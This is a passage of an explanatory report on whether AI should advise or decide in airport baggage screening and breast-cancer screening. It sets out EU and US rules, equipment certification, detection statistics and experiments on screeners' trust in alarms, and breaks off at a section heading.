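# Should AI advise or decide in airport baggage screening and medical diagnosis?

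## What is the difference between an AI that advises and one that decides?

Airports X-ray cabin bags to find bombs, guns and knives. Breast-screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms to find cancers early. For decades a trained person looked at every image. Software now also analyses many of them and returns a mark on the image, a risk score or a verdict.

An *advisory system* is an AI whose output a person must accept or reject before anything happens. A *deciding system* is an AI whose output takes effect without a person approving that case. The procedure around the software determines which kind it is, so the same program can advise in one building and decide in another. You can tell which it is doing by following a case from image to outcome and checking who could stop it at each step.

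### One bag, one mammogram

A passenger at a European airport puts a bag on the belt. The machine X-rays it, and the image appears in front of a screener, the security officer who inspects such images. Many airports also run an explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB), which marks areas that may contain explosive. Suppose it marks a dense block next to a laptop. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, describe two common ways to go on from there. Under *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener studies the marked area and decides whether the alarm stands. If the screener takes the block for cheese, the bag goes back to its owner unopened. Under the alternative, the alarm sends the bag straight to a secondary search, where officers test it for traces of explosive or unpack it, and the screener at the monitor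 has no say. (A person still gets the last word, since the officer who finds cheese will hand the bag back. The alarm decides only that the search takes place.)

Under EU law, whether a screener may resolve an explosives alarm alone depends on the equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a second screening by another method after an explosives alarm, unless the detection system dates from before July 2023 and runs without software for detecting other prohibited items. With those older systems, the screener may resolve the alarm alone unless the object remains unclear.

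With plain X-ray equipment, a screener must view every image, even if the machine marks nothing. With an explosives detection system, the regulation lets an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), software that detects items such as guns and knives, analyse the image instead. If neither system raises an alarm, the bag can reach the aircraft without anyone having seen its image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) already accepted "auto clear software" in place of a screener viewing the image.

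*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening in Germany. Two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If neither finds anything suspicious, the case ends there. If at least one does, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after the conference, the clinic recalls the woman for ultrasound, further X-rays or other tests, and some women then have a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the study, doctors recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and diagnosed breast cancer in about 6.

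The AI in PRAIM advised radiologists in two ways. It tagged examinations that it scored as highly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert with a suggested location when a radiologist had read an examination as unsuspicious but the software had scored it as highly suspicious. The radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and rejected the rest. The software's maker, the Berlin company Vara, has since obtained European certification for a version that reports clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them, so in those cases the software decides that the woman will be told her result is normal.

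### Four stages, and who holds the veto

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a standard way to describe what software has taken over from people. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the checkpoint, the scanner gathers the information and the EDSCB does part of the analysis. The screener chooses what to do next under on-screen alarm resolution, whereas the alarm determines it automatically under the alternative. The last stage stays manual in both, because an officer has to open the bag.

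*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks automation on a single scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. A single scale fits bag screening badly, because the same checkpoint can automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the search. But the middle levels make a useful distinction between a computer that acts only if a person approves and one that acts unless a person objects in time.

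The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that describe medical services in the United States, uses much the same distinction. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous class into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must implement or reject it. At Level II, the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it starts. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a doctor steps in. Level I software is still advisory in the sense defined above, because the label "autonomous" describes how the software reaches its conclusion, not who can stop the result.

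A doctor's right to object to an AI's judgment means little without time to use it. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. Some of that gap would exist without the tag, because plainly healthy images are quicker to read, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time the radiologists who worked without AI. The consensus conference still reviewed 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, and doctors found 20 cancers among them.

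If the 16 seconds were cut to two, a radiologist would still sign every report, as the written procedure requires, but the tag would in effect be the decision. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) distinguishes a "hard" rule-out system, which removes examinations from the radiologist's worklist, from a "soft" one, which marks them as negative and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The two are very different in law and in written procedure, but in practice a soft system gradually becomes a hard one as the workload grows.

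### The arrangements

Five arrangements cover most of what airports and clinics do or propose.

| Arrangement | What the output does | Who can stop it | Bag example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a suspicious area | Points a reader to a place in the image | The reader | A frame around possible explosive, which the screener confirms or cancels | An alert on a mammogram that a radiologist has just read as normal |
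| Triage | Sorts cases by risk and so sets how much human attention each gets | The reader, given enough time | Labels that grade X-ray images from "danger" to "safe" | A "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist |
| Automatic referral | Sends the case to a further check | Only the person who does the further check | An explosives alarm that sends the bag straight to a search | A high score that sends a woman to extra imaging after two normal readings |
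| Automatic clearance | Ends the inspection | Nobody | Alarm-only viewing, in which screeners see only images with an alarm | A mammogram that software reports as normal and no radiologist reads |
| Deciding both ways | Refers or clears every case | After an alarm, the person who does the further check; otherwise nobody | Bags with an alarm go to a search and all others go to their owners | Software that reads retinal photographs of people with diabetes and either refers them or does not |

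Some of these are used at scale, and others exist mainly in studies. The graded labels come from Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), a small laboratory experiment on subway screening. In April 2026, the manufacturer Smiths Detection won a certification that clears the way for alarm-only viewing at European airports, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (2026). Vara describes IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs, as the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging.

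The extra-imaging example comes from a Swedish study of past mammograms that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2020 and that *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* reviews. The study used one score with two thresholds. Women below the lower threshold went to a stream with no radiologist. Women above the upper threshold went to enhanced assessment, even though two radiologists had seen nothing wrong. Everyone in between got the ordinary human reading. So a system can decide the cases at both ends of its scale, where its confidence is highest, and leave the rest to radiologists.

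An AI can also decide only some cases, either the bags that trigger an alarm or the bags that don't. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared on-screen alarm resolution with an "automated decision by the machine" after an alarm. Zhou uses "automated decision" for a mode that acts when there is no alarm, hiding every bag the software judges safe and leaving the human to recheck the rest. Treating both as evidence about "letting the AI decide" confuses two policies with opposite risks.

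### Measuring a detector

Any yes-or-no inspection has four possible outcomes: a hit (a real threat is flagged), a miss (a real threat is passed), a false alarm (a harmless case is flagged) and a correct rejection (a harmless case is passed). The usual measures of performance are calculated from how often each outcome occurs.

- *Sensitivity*, or the hit rate, is the share of real threats or diseases that the inspection detects.
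- The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Specificity* is one minus this rate.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low, apparently in part because the study followed the women for 39 months, so cancers that surfaced long after the reading could count as misses. The AI found more cancers but also flagged slightly more healthy women. It may have been better at telling the two groups apart, or it may only have had a lower threshold for flagging.

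Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such judgements, answers with a single number:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A detector that flags threats and harmless cases equally often has a d′ of zero. In the British data d′ comes to about 1.7 for the AI and 1.5 for the first reader, so the AI did separate the two groups somewhat better. (Zhou, like many psychologists, calls d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the hit rate.)

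d′ is useful because a machine can raise its hit rate just by flagging more bags. Huegli and colleagues report hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for modern EDSCB. A machine with 75% hits and 6% false alarms has a d′ of 2.2, while one with 90% and 20% has a d′ of 2.1. They are almost equally good at telling explosives from harmless items, but the second has a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The software cannot determine where to put that threshold, because that depends on which error people prefer.

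### Why referral and clearance carry different risks

When a machine and a person work together, the result depends on whose judgment counts when they disagree. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the medical names for the two ways of settling this. In a rule-in scheme, or "believe the positive", a case counts as positive if either reader flags it, as in automatic referral. In a rule-out scheme, or "believe the negative", a case counts as negative if either reader passes it. Automatic clearance works this way because the human never sees the cases the machine passes.

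Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine detects 90% of threats with a 5% false alarm rate, that a screener working alone detects 80% with a 10% false alarm rate, and that their errors are independent. Under automatic referral, a threat gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time. Together they detect 98% of threats, but the false alarm rate rises to 14.5%. Under automatic clearance, both must flag a threat to raise an alarm, so they detect only 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of threats, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%.

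If the screener works as before, referral can only add detections, while clearance can only remove them. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) likewise notes that a mammography device that wrongly removes a cancer from review can cause a miss that a radiologist would have prevented. The radiologist can't recover that case by being more cautious, because they never see the image.

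How much clearance lowers sensitivity depends on which threats the machine misses. If the screener would have missed them all anyway, sensitivity stays at the screener's own 80%. If the screener would have caught them all, it falls to 70%. Mastrianni and colleagues prove a general version, using the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the reader's threshold moves. For a rule-out scheme, this area grows when the machine's and radiologist's scores agree more closely on diseased cases, and shrinks when they agree more closely on healthy ones. The opposite holds for a rule-in scheme. A machine that clears cases should therefore agree with the radiologist on the hard cancers, while one that gives a second opinion should differ. The machine's own hit rate is not enough to determine which role it suits.

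All of this assumes that people read the remaining cases as they did before, and they may not. They could use the time they save to look longer at each case, and knowing that the software has already removed the easy cases could make them more suspicious. Studies that apply a clearance rule to old readings can't detect either effect. The mix of cases changes less than one might expect. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* estimates that clearing half of the cancer-free mammograms would raise the share with cancer among the rest only from 0.5% to about 1%.

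### One threat in a thousand bags

Rarity changes what an alarm means. Suppose one bag in 1,000 holds a threat, and a machine detects 90% of threats with 5% false alarms. Out of 100,000 bags:

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The machine flags about 51 bags in every 1,000. Of these alarms, 90 in 5,085 are real, a positive predictive value of 1.8%. About 1 in 9,500 of the bags it doesn't flag holds a threat. The machine itself is sound, with a d′ of 2.9, well above the values worked out for EDSCB. Most of its alarms are false because there are 999 harmless bags for every dangerous one, so the 5% of harmless bags it flags far outnumber the 90% of dangerous bags it catches. Threats are even rarer at real checkpoints. With one threat per million bags, the same machine would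 raise more than 55,000 false alarms for each real one.

Huegli and colleagues gave their simulated EDSCB a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and put explosives in 4.2% of the images, so about 27% of its alarms were real. A screener at an airport may never see a real alarm outside a test. This difference matters when interpreting the experiments because *compliance*, how often a person acts on the machine's alarms, depends on the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real), according to research summarised in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021). People who hear mostly false alarms learn to ignore them. Automatic referral prevents this, but requires 51 searches per 1,000 bags.

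Letting a machine clear cases could save much more work. A screener who could skip every image without an alarm would skip 949 of every 1,000. When threats are rare, the share of cases that a machine clears is almost exactly its specificity, so even a modest detector can remove most of the work. The same is true of breast screening, where around 97% of mammograms are normal by Vara's figure and European programmes read each one twice. The risk per case also looks very small. In PRAIM, doctors found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or about 1 in 7,700, which is close to the rate for the invented bags. That figure leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

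Missed threats are also harder to discover than false alarms. An officer finds out about a false alarm within a few minutes by opening the bag, but nobody learns of a threat in a cleared bag unless someone uses it or stumbles on it. Spot checks don't help much. Suppose the machine's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, and officers reopened 1,000 cleared bags at random. They would find no threat about 81% of the time, compared with about 90% if the machine were working properly, so finding none would give them almost no evidence about whether the miss rate had changed.

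Airports have long had this problem with human screeners, because real threats turn up too rarely to give them any feedback on their work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the usual remedy, which is to project stored pictures of weapons and bombs onto images of real bags. Medicine gets some feedback from real cases called *interval cancers*, which doctors find between a normal screening result and the next screening. This feedback arrives months or years late, and unless someone checks the old images, it does not show whether the tumour was visible when the software passed the scan.

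## How much do baggage scanners decide at airports today?

Scanners already decide what happens to most checked bags. At one US airport with a new baggage system, about 19 bags in 20 go to the aircraft without anyone looking at their images. At the checkpoint, a person usually still looks at the image of each cabin bag. European rules allow software to replace that person, and in 2026 the first two products passed the European laboratory tests for this use.

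### Checked bags

A checked bag travels by conveyor from the check-in desk to an explosives detection system. Modern systems use a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which X-rays the bag from many angles and builds a three-dimensional image. Software estimates properties such as the density of each material in the bag and compares them with those of explosives. If the software raises no alarm, the conveyor carries the bag on to its flight.

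Automatic clearance has been routine for checked bags in the United States for nearly twenty years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2008), which oversees screening at US airports, described "in-line" systems that sent a bag's image to officers in a resolution room when the bag triggered an alarm. At the time, more than half of the two million people who flew each day used airports with such systems. Under TSA's 2020 design standards, excerpted in BEUMER Group's *Integrated screening with ICS*, bags with an alarm go to an inspection area and cleared bags go to sorting.

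The trade magazine Airport Improvement (2026) gives figures for Punta Gorda Airport in Florida, which began using a new system in February 2026. "TSA screeners only receive images on alarm," an interviewee says. Nearly 95% of bags pass without further screening, and officers open fewer than 1%. So out of 1,000 bags, a little over 50 raise an alarm, and officers clear at least four in five of those by viewing images on a screen. These are round numbers from one airport, and alarm rates elsewhere may differ.

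Each check after an alarm is slower than the one before. First, an officer in the resolution room studies the CT image while the bag keeps moving. If the officer clears the bag before it reaches a fork in the conveyor, it rejoins the others. Punta Gorda's designers added a second fork further along to give officers more time, and most bags that miss the first fork leave at the second. Any bag still not cleared, even if only because an officer ran out of time, goes to an inspection room rather than the aircraft. There, an officer scans its tag, calls up its image and searches it by hand. Officers also use machines that detect traces of explosive, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

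In this report's terms, the scanner decides when it finds nothing and advises when it finds something. German airports also check hold bags in stages, using two or three, according to *Luftsicherheit im Blick* (2017), a guide from the German airports' association, ADV.

The speed of the belt makes it hard for people to view every bag. In *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, Bahic reports a standard calculation from the manufacturer Smiths Detection. If bags are 80 cm long, with gaps of 20 cm, and the belt moves at half a metre per second, 1,800 bags pass each hour, or one every two seconds. Nobody can inspect a three-dimensional image in two seconds, so viewing every bag would take a whole team for each machine. If only the 5% of bags that raise an alarm need viewing, each machine produces 90 images an hour for people to inspect, or one every 40 seconds.

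### Cabin bags

Checked bags suit this treatment because the main danger in the hold is a bomb. Passengers can't reach a knife packed there until after landing. They can reach their cabin bags during the flight, so checkpoints must look for weapons as well as explosives, and they have mostly relied on screeners to spot weapons by eye.

The explosives detector for cabin bags (EDSCB) works on the same principle as the one for checked bags. Under the European Commission's 2023 rules, explosives detection systems must raise an alarm when they detect explosive or when an object prevents them from checking for it, so an alarm does not always mean that the system detected explosive.

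With on-screen alarm resolution, the screener deals with both kinds of alarm at the monitor. At a new checkpoint in Denver, an officer can rotate the CT image, examine a possible threat from all sides and often resolve the alarm without opening the bag (TSA, 2024). The alternative is to send every bag with an alarm to a second check. On Smiths Detection's checkpoint scanner, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, the conveyor can divert a tray to a recheck position when the software raises an alarm, while the other trays keep moving. According to the manufacturer's figures in Bahic's article, the scanner handles 850 to 900 trays an hour, or about one every four seconds.

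Most bags raise no explosives alarm, but under either procedure somebody still has to check them for guns and knives.

### Software that looks for guns and knives

An automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) takes over that search. The Swiss research centre CASRA used funding from the Swiss aviation regulator to survey ten vendors for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), which describes how these systems work. Explosives detectors recognise materials. APIDS also recognise objects by their shape, using deep learning, which finds patterns in large numbers of example images. The software typically takes from under a second to a few seconds per image, and it marks what it finds with a coloured box on the screener's monitor. Most products can also name the type of object, though vendors usually leave that feature off in operation. Few display the software's confidence level.

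If the screener views every image anyway, the box is advice. Under alarm-only viewing, the software also decides which images the screener never sees.

EU law treats the possible results differently. In a lane that has both an explosives detector and APIDS and uses alarm-only viewing, the 2023 rules work out as follows:

| Result | What happens next | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | The bag goes to its owner, and no one need view the image | Automatic clearance |
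| APIDS alarm | The screener must be satisfied that the bag holds no prohibited item | Advisory system |
| Explosives alarm | Staff must screen the bag again by another method | Automatic referral |

So a single lane can use three of the arrangements described earlier, and whether "the AI decides" depends on which alarm sounded, if any. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the aviation security rules again in February 2026 but left the provisions on cabin bags unchanged.

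An airport that adds APIDS to an older explosives detector loses the exemption that let its screeners resolve explosives alarms at the monitor. Screeners spend less time viewing images, but some of the time saved goes to extra searches.

As a rough calculation, suppose a lane handles 900 harmless trays an hour and APIDS flags 5% of them, a little above the average that vendors reported to CASRA. The screener then has 45 APIDS alarms to resolve each hour instead of 900 images to view. At the false alarm rates of 6–20% that Huegli and colleagues report, the explosives detector would send 54 to 180 trays an hour to a second check. If the two kinds of alarm are independent, between 76% and 89% of trays pass without a person looking at them. Most of the remaining work comes from the explosives detector, so a better APIDS would reduce it only a little.

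### What the European listing covers

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, runs the laboratory tests for security equipment. Its list of APIDS from 7 January 2026 had one entry, from the software company SeeTrue (ECAC, 2026). Smiths Detection's iCMORE software followed on 10 April, and the 28 July list has only these two developers (ECAC, 2026). Both were among the ten vendors that CASRA surveyed in 2023.

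Each entry covers a specific configuration. SeeTrue's lists one version of its algorithm, two scanner models, three types of tray and a "concept of operations", the document that sets out how staff use the equipment. Smiths Detection's lists two versions of its algorithm and two models of its own scanner. Manufacturers cannot change these details freely. ECAC's management group had to endorse a change to the Smiths entry in May as not affecting detection.

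Both products met "Standard 1", one of three standards the EU has set for such software. The European Commission does not publish the separate decision that contains the detailed requirements, and ECAC's list gives no detection or false alarm rates. Outsiders can therefore learn that a product passed, but not what it had to detect, how often, or by what margin it passed.

Equipment that passes still needs national approval or certification before an airport may use it. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, equipment that meets a standard becomes eligible for the "EU Stamp", a marking that new equipment generally needs before an airport may install it. Each country's aviation security authority must then approve or certify the equipment. ECAC states explicitly that its own evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification.

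The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced an "ECAC certification" that "clears the way for alarm-only screening". In Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection achieves certification for AI-driven baggage screening solution*, one of the company's directors said that automated detection had "moved from concept to certified reality". The claim about alarm-only screening is fair in that EU law allows the practice and the software has passed the European test. But a national authority still has to allow it, and an airport has to choose it. The unpublished decision also sets conditions on cabin screening.

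National approval can be a hurdle. In the United Kingdom, which keeps its own list, the Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* sorts explosives detectors into three tiers. Airports may use C1 equipment but need special approval for C2 and C3. National authorities can also approve software before ECAC lists it, as the Netherlands and Germany both did with Smiths Detection's, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

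### Frankfurt and Maastricht Aachen

Frankfurt was one of the airports that adopted APIDS before the listing. In January 2026 its operator, Fraport, announced that the system was running in all its terminals, on more than 50 CT scanners from Smiths Detection. The German interior ministry defined the certification requirements with the Federal Police, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Airport Industry-News' *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport* describes Frankfurt as the first European airport to introduce the technology.

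Fraport describes the software as a help to staff in evaluating X-ray images, and staff make the final decision about any item it finds. The system is probably advisory, but staff would also make the final decision about those items under alarm-only viewing, where no one looks at the images on which the software found nothing. Fraport's announcement, as reported, does not make clear whether anyone looks at those images.

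Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using AI to screen checked bags on 1 July 2026. According to Passenger Terminal Today, it is the first airport in the world to do so. The scanner, also made by Smiths Detection, analyses three-dimensional images with self-learning algorithms. The companies say that it detects threats more accurately and raises fewer false alarms, but they have published no figures to support this.

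The "AI-driven" screening at Maastricht is less new than the term suggests. Machines were clearing checked bags without human review long before, and the new algorithms change how well they do it. Frankfurt introduced AI into a task that people were doing, which may be why Fraport emphasizes the human decision while Maastricht emphasizes efficiency.

The airport also cites the system's capacity, more than 1,800 bags an hour, as evidence of that efficiency. The standard calculation gives this figure from belt speed and bag length alone, so it is evidence of a fast belt. Better algorithms would change the share of bags that raise an alarm.

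The airport expects the new system's added layer of software to keep learning, so that it can recognise new materials and types of packaging. In Europe, however, ECAC's evaluation is valid only for the configuration that its laboratories tested. A retrained algorithm is a different version, so regulators must either test each new version or accept without testing that it resembles the last.

### The United States

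The United States still relies on officers at monitors to screen cabin bags. As of 6 July 2026, TSA had 1,162 CT scanners at checkpoints in 296 airports, according to AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*, and officers rotate and inspect the images. In 2024 David Pekoske, then TSA's head, told Congress that officers would review well over six million images on a busy summer day. TSA had found in its own testing that constantly viewing images was "very fatiguing", according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports*. The agency was then still planning to use AI to detect prohibited items, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024).

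It has since reached some checkpoints. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software had received TSA certification for use with one model of CT scanner. The company first installed it at Indianapolis, in lanes for PreCheck, TSA's programme for pre-vetted travellers. It then added several lanes at airports in cities hosting the football World Cup. The software shows its results on the operator's screen, as an advisory system would.

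In August, Smiths Detection announced a TSA certification for software that assesses images of cabin bags and identifies "those requiring operator attention". This could mean that the software draws boxes on images an officer views anyway, or that it decides which images the officer sees. The announcement also presents the product as software for prohibited items but describes the certification level as TSA's strictest standard for detecting explosives, which European rules treat separately from detecting prohibited items.

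The fullest official statement is *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ICAO, 2026), a paper that the United States submitted in May 2026 to a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. It says that TSA's algorithm for prohibited items allows officers "to focus on alarmed bags", which implies that they look less at other bags, or not at all. It also promises human oversight "for complex or ambiguous situations" and AI tools that "support—not replace" the expertise of staff. That oversight would not obviously cover a bag without an alarm, because the software detects nothing complex or ambiguous in it. The paper does not commit TSA to having officers view only the cabin bags that trigger alarms, but it does not rule this out.

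Europe and the United States may eventually share test results. TSA joined ECAC's testing programme as an associated authority in June 2025, though it still certifies equipment for US airports itself.

### How well does the software work?

The best public figures for APIDS come from the vendors themselves. Most vendors that answered CASRA's question in 2023 reported detecting more than 80% of prohibited items in almost every category, and often more than 90%. Reported false alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10% and averaged below 5%. Some vendors disclosed nothing. CASRA warns that the results are not comparable, because each vendor used its own set of items, and treats them as a rough guide. The figures are also three years old, and the software has probably improved since then.

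If screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm, software that detects 90% of weapons would let most of the other 10% into the cabin without a person checking the image. That could still be better than relying on a tired person who views hundreds of images an hour, but comparing the two requires the screener's miss rate under the same conditions.

The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises an EU-funded study from February 2026. The study found that many vendors make great claims for their products, but that these claims have been difficult to verify independently. It describes the systems as "data constrained" because prohibited items are so rare in real baggage that developers struggle to collect enough images of them. It also recommends clearer standards for performance and testing, with firearms-trafficking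 experts helping to keep them up to date.

ECAC's tests partly address the first complaint. SeeTrue's product had passed them seven weeks before the study appeared, and vendors do not own the laboratories. But the published results show only that a product passed, so an airport cannot use them to compare two products, and the public cannot learn from them how many weapons either one misses. There are obvious security reasons for keeping detailed results secret, but an overall detection rate and false alarm rate would reveal much less, and researchers have published ranges for these rates for explosives detectors.

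To address a shortage of data, the study proposes a large European library of X-ray images for training and testing. The project behind the study develops AI detection itself, so it has some interest in this proposal, but the shortage is real. Vendors told CASRA that an APIDS needs hundreds if not thousands of images to learn a single type of item, and for each real image someone must pack a prohibited item into a bag and scan it.

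Synthetic images are a cheaper source of training images. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security offered developers a set of 250 artificial X-ray images of baggage in the summer of 2026. By the vendors' estimate, that is barely enough to teach a system to recognize one type of item, but the department says the method can produce images in large numbers.

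TSA wants to use synthetic images in certification tests as well as in training. This would let testers try far more situations than they could stage with real bags. But software can learn to spot the traces that image generation leaves behind. If the training and test images came from similar generators, such software could score well in the laboratory and worse at the checkpoint. TSA and its parent department are working on a test of whether an algorithm responds to the threat itself or to irrelevant details in the image.

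## Do screeners find more when the machine advises or when it decides?

Experiments with working airport screeners have found that more explosives reach a search when the machine's alarm sends the bag there than when a screener can cancel the alarm. The difference is clearest for explosives that people struggle to recognise in an X-ray image. Officers also open more harmless bags when screeners can't cancel alarms. There is hardly any experimental evidence for letting the machine clear bags that nobody looks at.

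Most of the experiments come from one Swiss research group and use nearly the same method. Screeners at a simulator view X-ray images of bags, a few of which contain a gun, a knife or a bomb. Red frames imitate the alarms of an explosives detector. The screener has a few seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK", and a target counts as detected if the bag would go to a search, though nobody actually searches it.

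### Resolution against referral

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* reports the most direct comparison. In two experiments at two international airports, Hättenschwiler and colleagues had screeners work without a detector, with a detector whose alarms they could clear on screen, or with one that automatically sent every bag that raised an alarm to a search. Detection was best with automatic referral, but slightly more harmless bags were searched. The researchers judged this increase acceptable at a working checkpoint.

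Referral was always likely to detect more. The experiments were needed to show whether screeners cancel enough true alarms for the difference to matter.

They also showed who needs the machine, and for what. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, usually joined by wires, and trained screeners learn to spot these parts. A bare explosive has none of them and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. It is still dangerous, because someone could combine it with the other parts after the checkpoint. Experienced screeners found complete bombs well without help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job found substantially more of both. (The screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with such aids, so experience may not explain the whole gap.)

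### The cry-wolf effect

In 2020, Huegli and two colleagues tested 122 screeners who resolved alarms on screen. Each worked with one of three simulated machines, which CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes in detail. The first resembled the detectors then in use, the second had a higher threshold for raising an alarm, and the third imitated a policy of switching the detector on for only a quarter of bags.

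| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms screeners upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners let through about half of the hard targets that the first machine had correctly marked. Screeners using the machine found fewer bare explosives than it would have found alone. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have had many false alarms stop acting on true ones.

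Screeners upheld true alarms more often than false ones, but the last two columns of the table don't show this. The share of alarms that screeners upheld nearly matches the share that were true. That would happen if screeners upheld alarms at random at that rate, but also if they upheld every true alarm and no false one. To judge how well screeners are doing, we therefore need to know which alarms they cancel, not just how many.

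Even a careful screener can cancel a true alarm. If 30% of alarms are real, any given alarm is probably false. The screener can recognize a complete bomb in the image but often can't recognize a bare explosive, and then a screener who wants to be right as often as possible will let the bag through. That aim is wrong because missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a bag needlessly.

The machine's alarms would be wrong more often at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that about 1–2% of the images screeners see there contain an explosive, nearly always a fake one from a projected image or a covert test. If the first machine marked these as reliably as it marked the explosives in the experiment, only 4–8% of its alarms would be correct.

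The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions to send every bag with an alarm to a second check when fewer than half of a machine's alarms are real. Practically any machine at an airport meets that condition. Even if 2% of bags held an explosive, a machine with an 86% hit rate would need a false alarm rate below 1.8% for most of its alarms to be real.

The cry-wolf effect does spare airports some unnecessary searches, which is the reason to let screeners resolve alarms. Screeners cancelled most of the first machine's false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags to a search as screeners whose machine had a quarter of its false alarm rate. CASRA reported in 2021 that most countries with these detectors used automatic referral, and that some let screeners resolve alarms on screen to keep the number of searches down.

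### Bombs inside laptops

In 2022, Huegli and colleagues made the task harder by building the bombs, guns and knives into laptops and other electrical devices. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second group saw the same trays and had a detector. A third had the detector but saw the devices inside packed bags, as at airports where passengers no longer take their laptops out. The analysis covered 98 screeners.

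The detector helped screeners find more bombs in trays, but it also nearly doubled the share of harmless trays they flagged. Both groups with a detector still found fewer bombs than the detector alone, which found 75%. Screeners let through 42% of the bombs the detector had marked in trays and 54% of those it had marked in bags.

Huegli and colleagues explain the second figure by the difficulty of recognising a true alarm in a cluttered image. But the screeners who looked at packed bags seem to have been about as good at telling true alarms from false ones as those who looked at trays, and seem to have needed more convincing before they upheld one. Screeners upheld 58% of true alarms and 13% of false alarms in trays, and 46% and 8% in bags. Both pairs give a d′, a measure of how well someone tells two groups apart, of about 1.3. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over many people.

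Screeners also missed 60% of the bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags when the detector failed to mark them. The researchers attributed this to screeners relying too much on the absence of a mark, a form of automation bias. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because no group searched packed bags without a detector. The bombs may simply have been too hard to see. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, so the result could depend heavily on which four the researchers chose.

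The recommended compromise is to let passengers leave electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue, as long as every bag with an explosives alarm goes to a second check.

### Alarms in the wrong place

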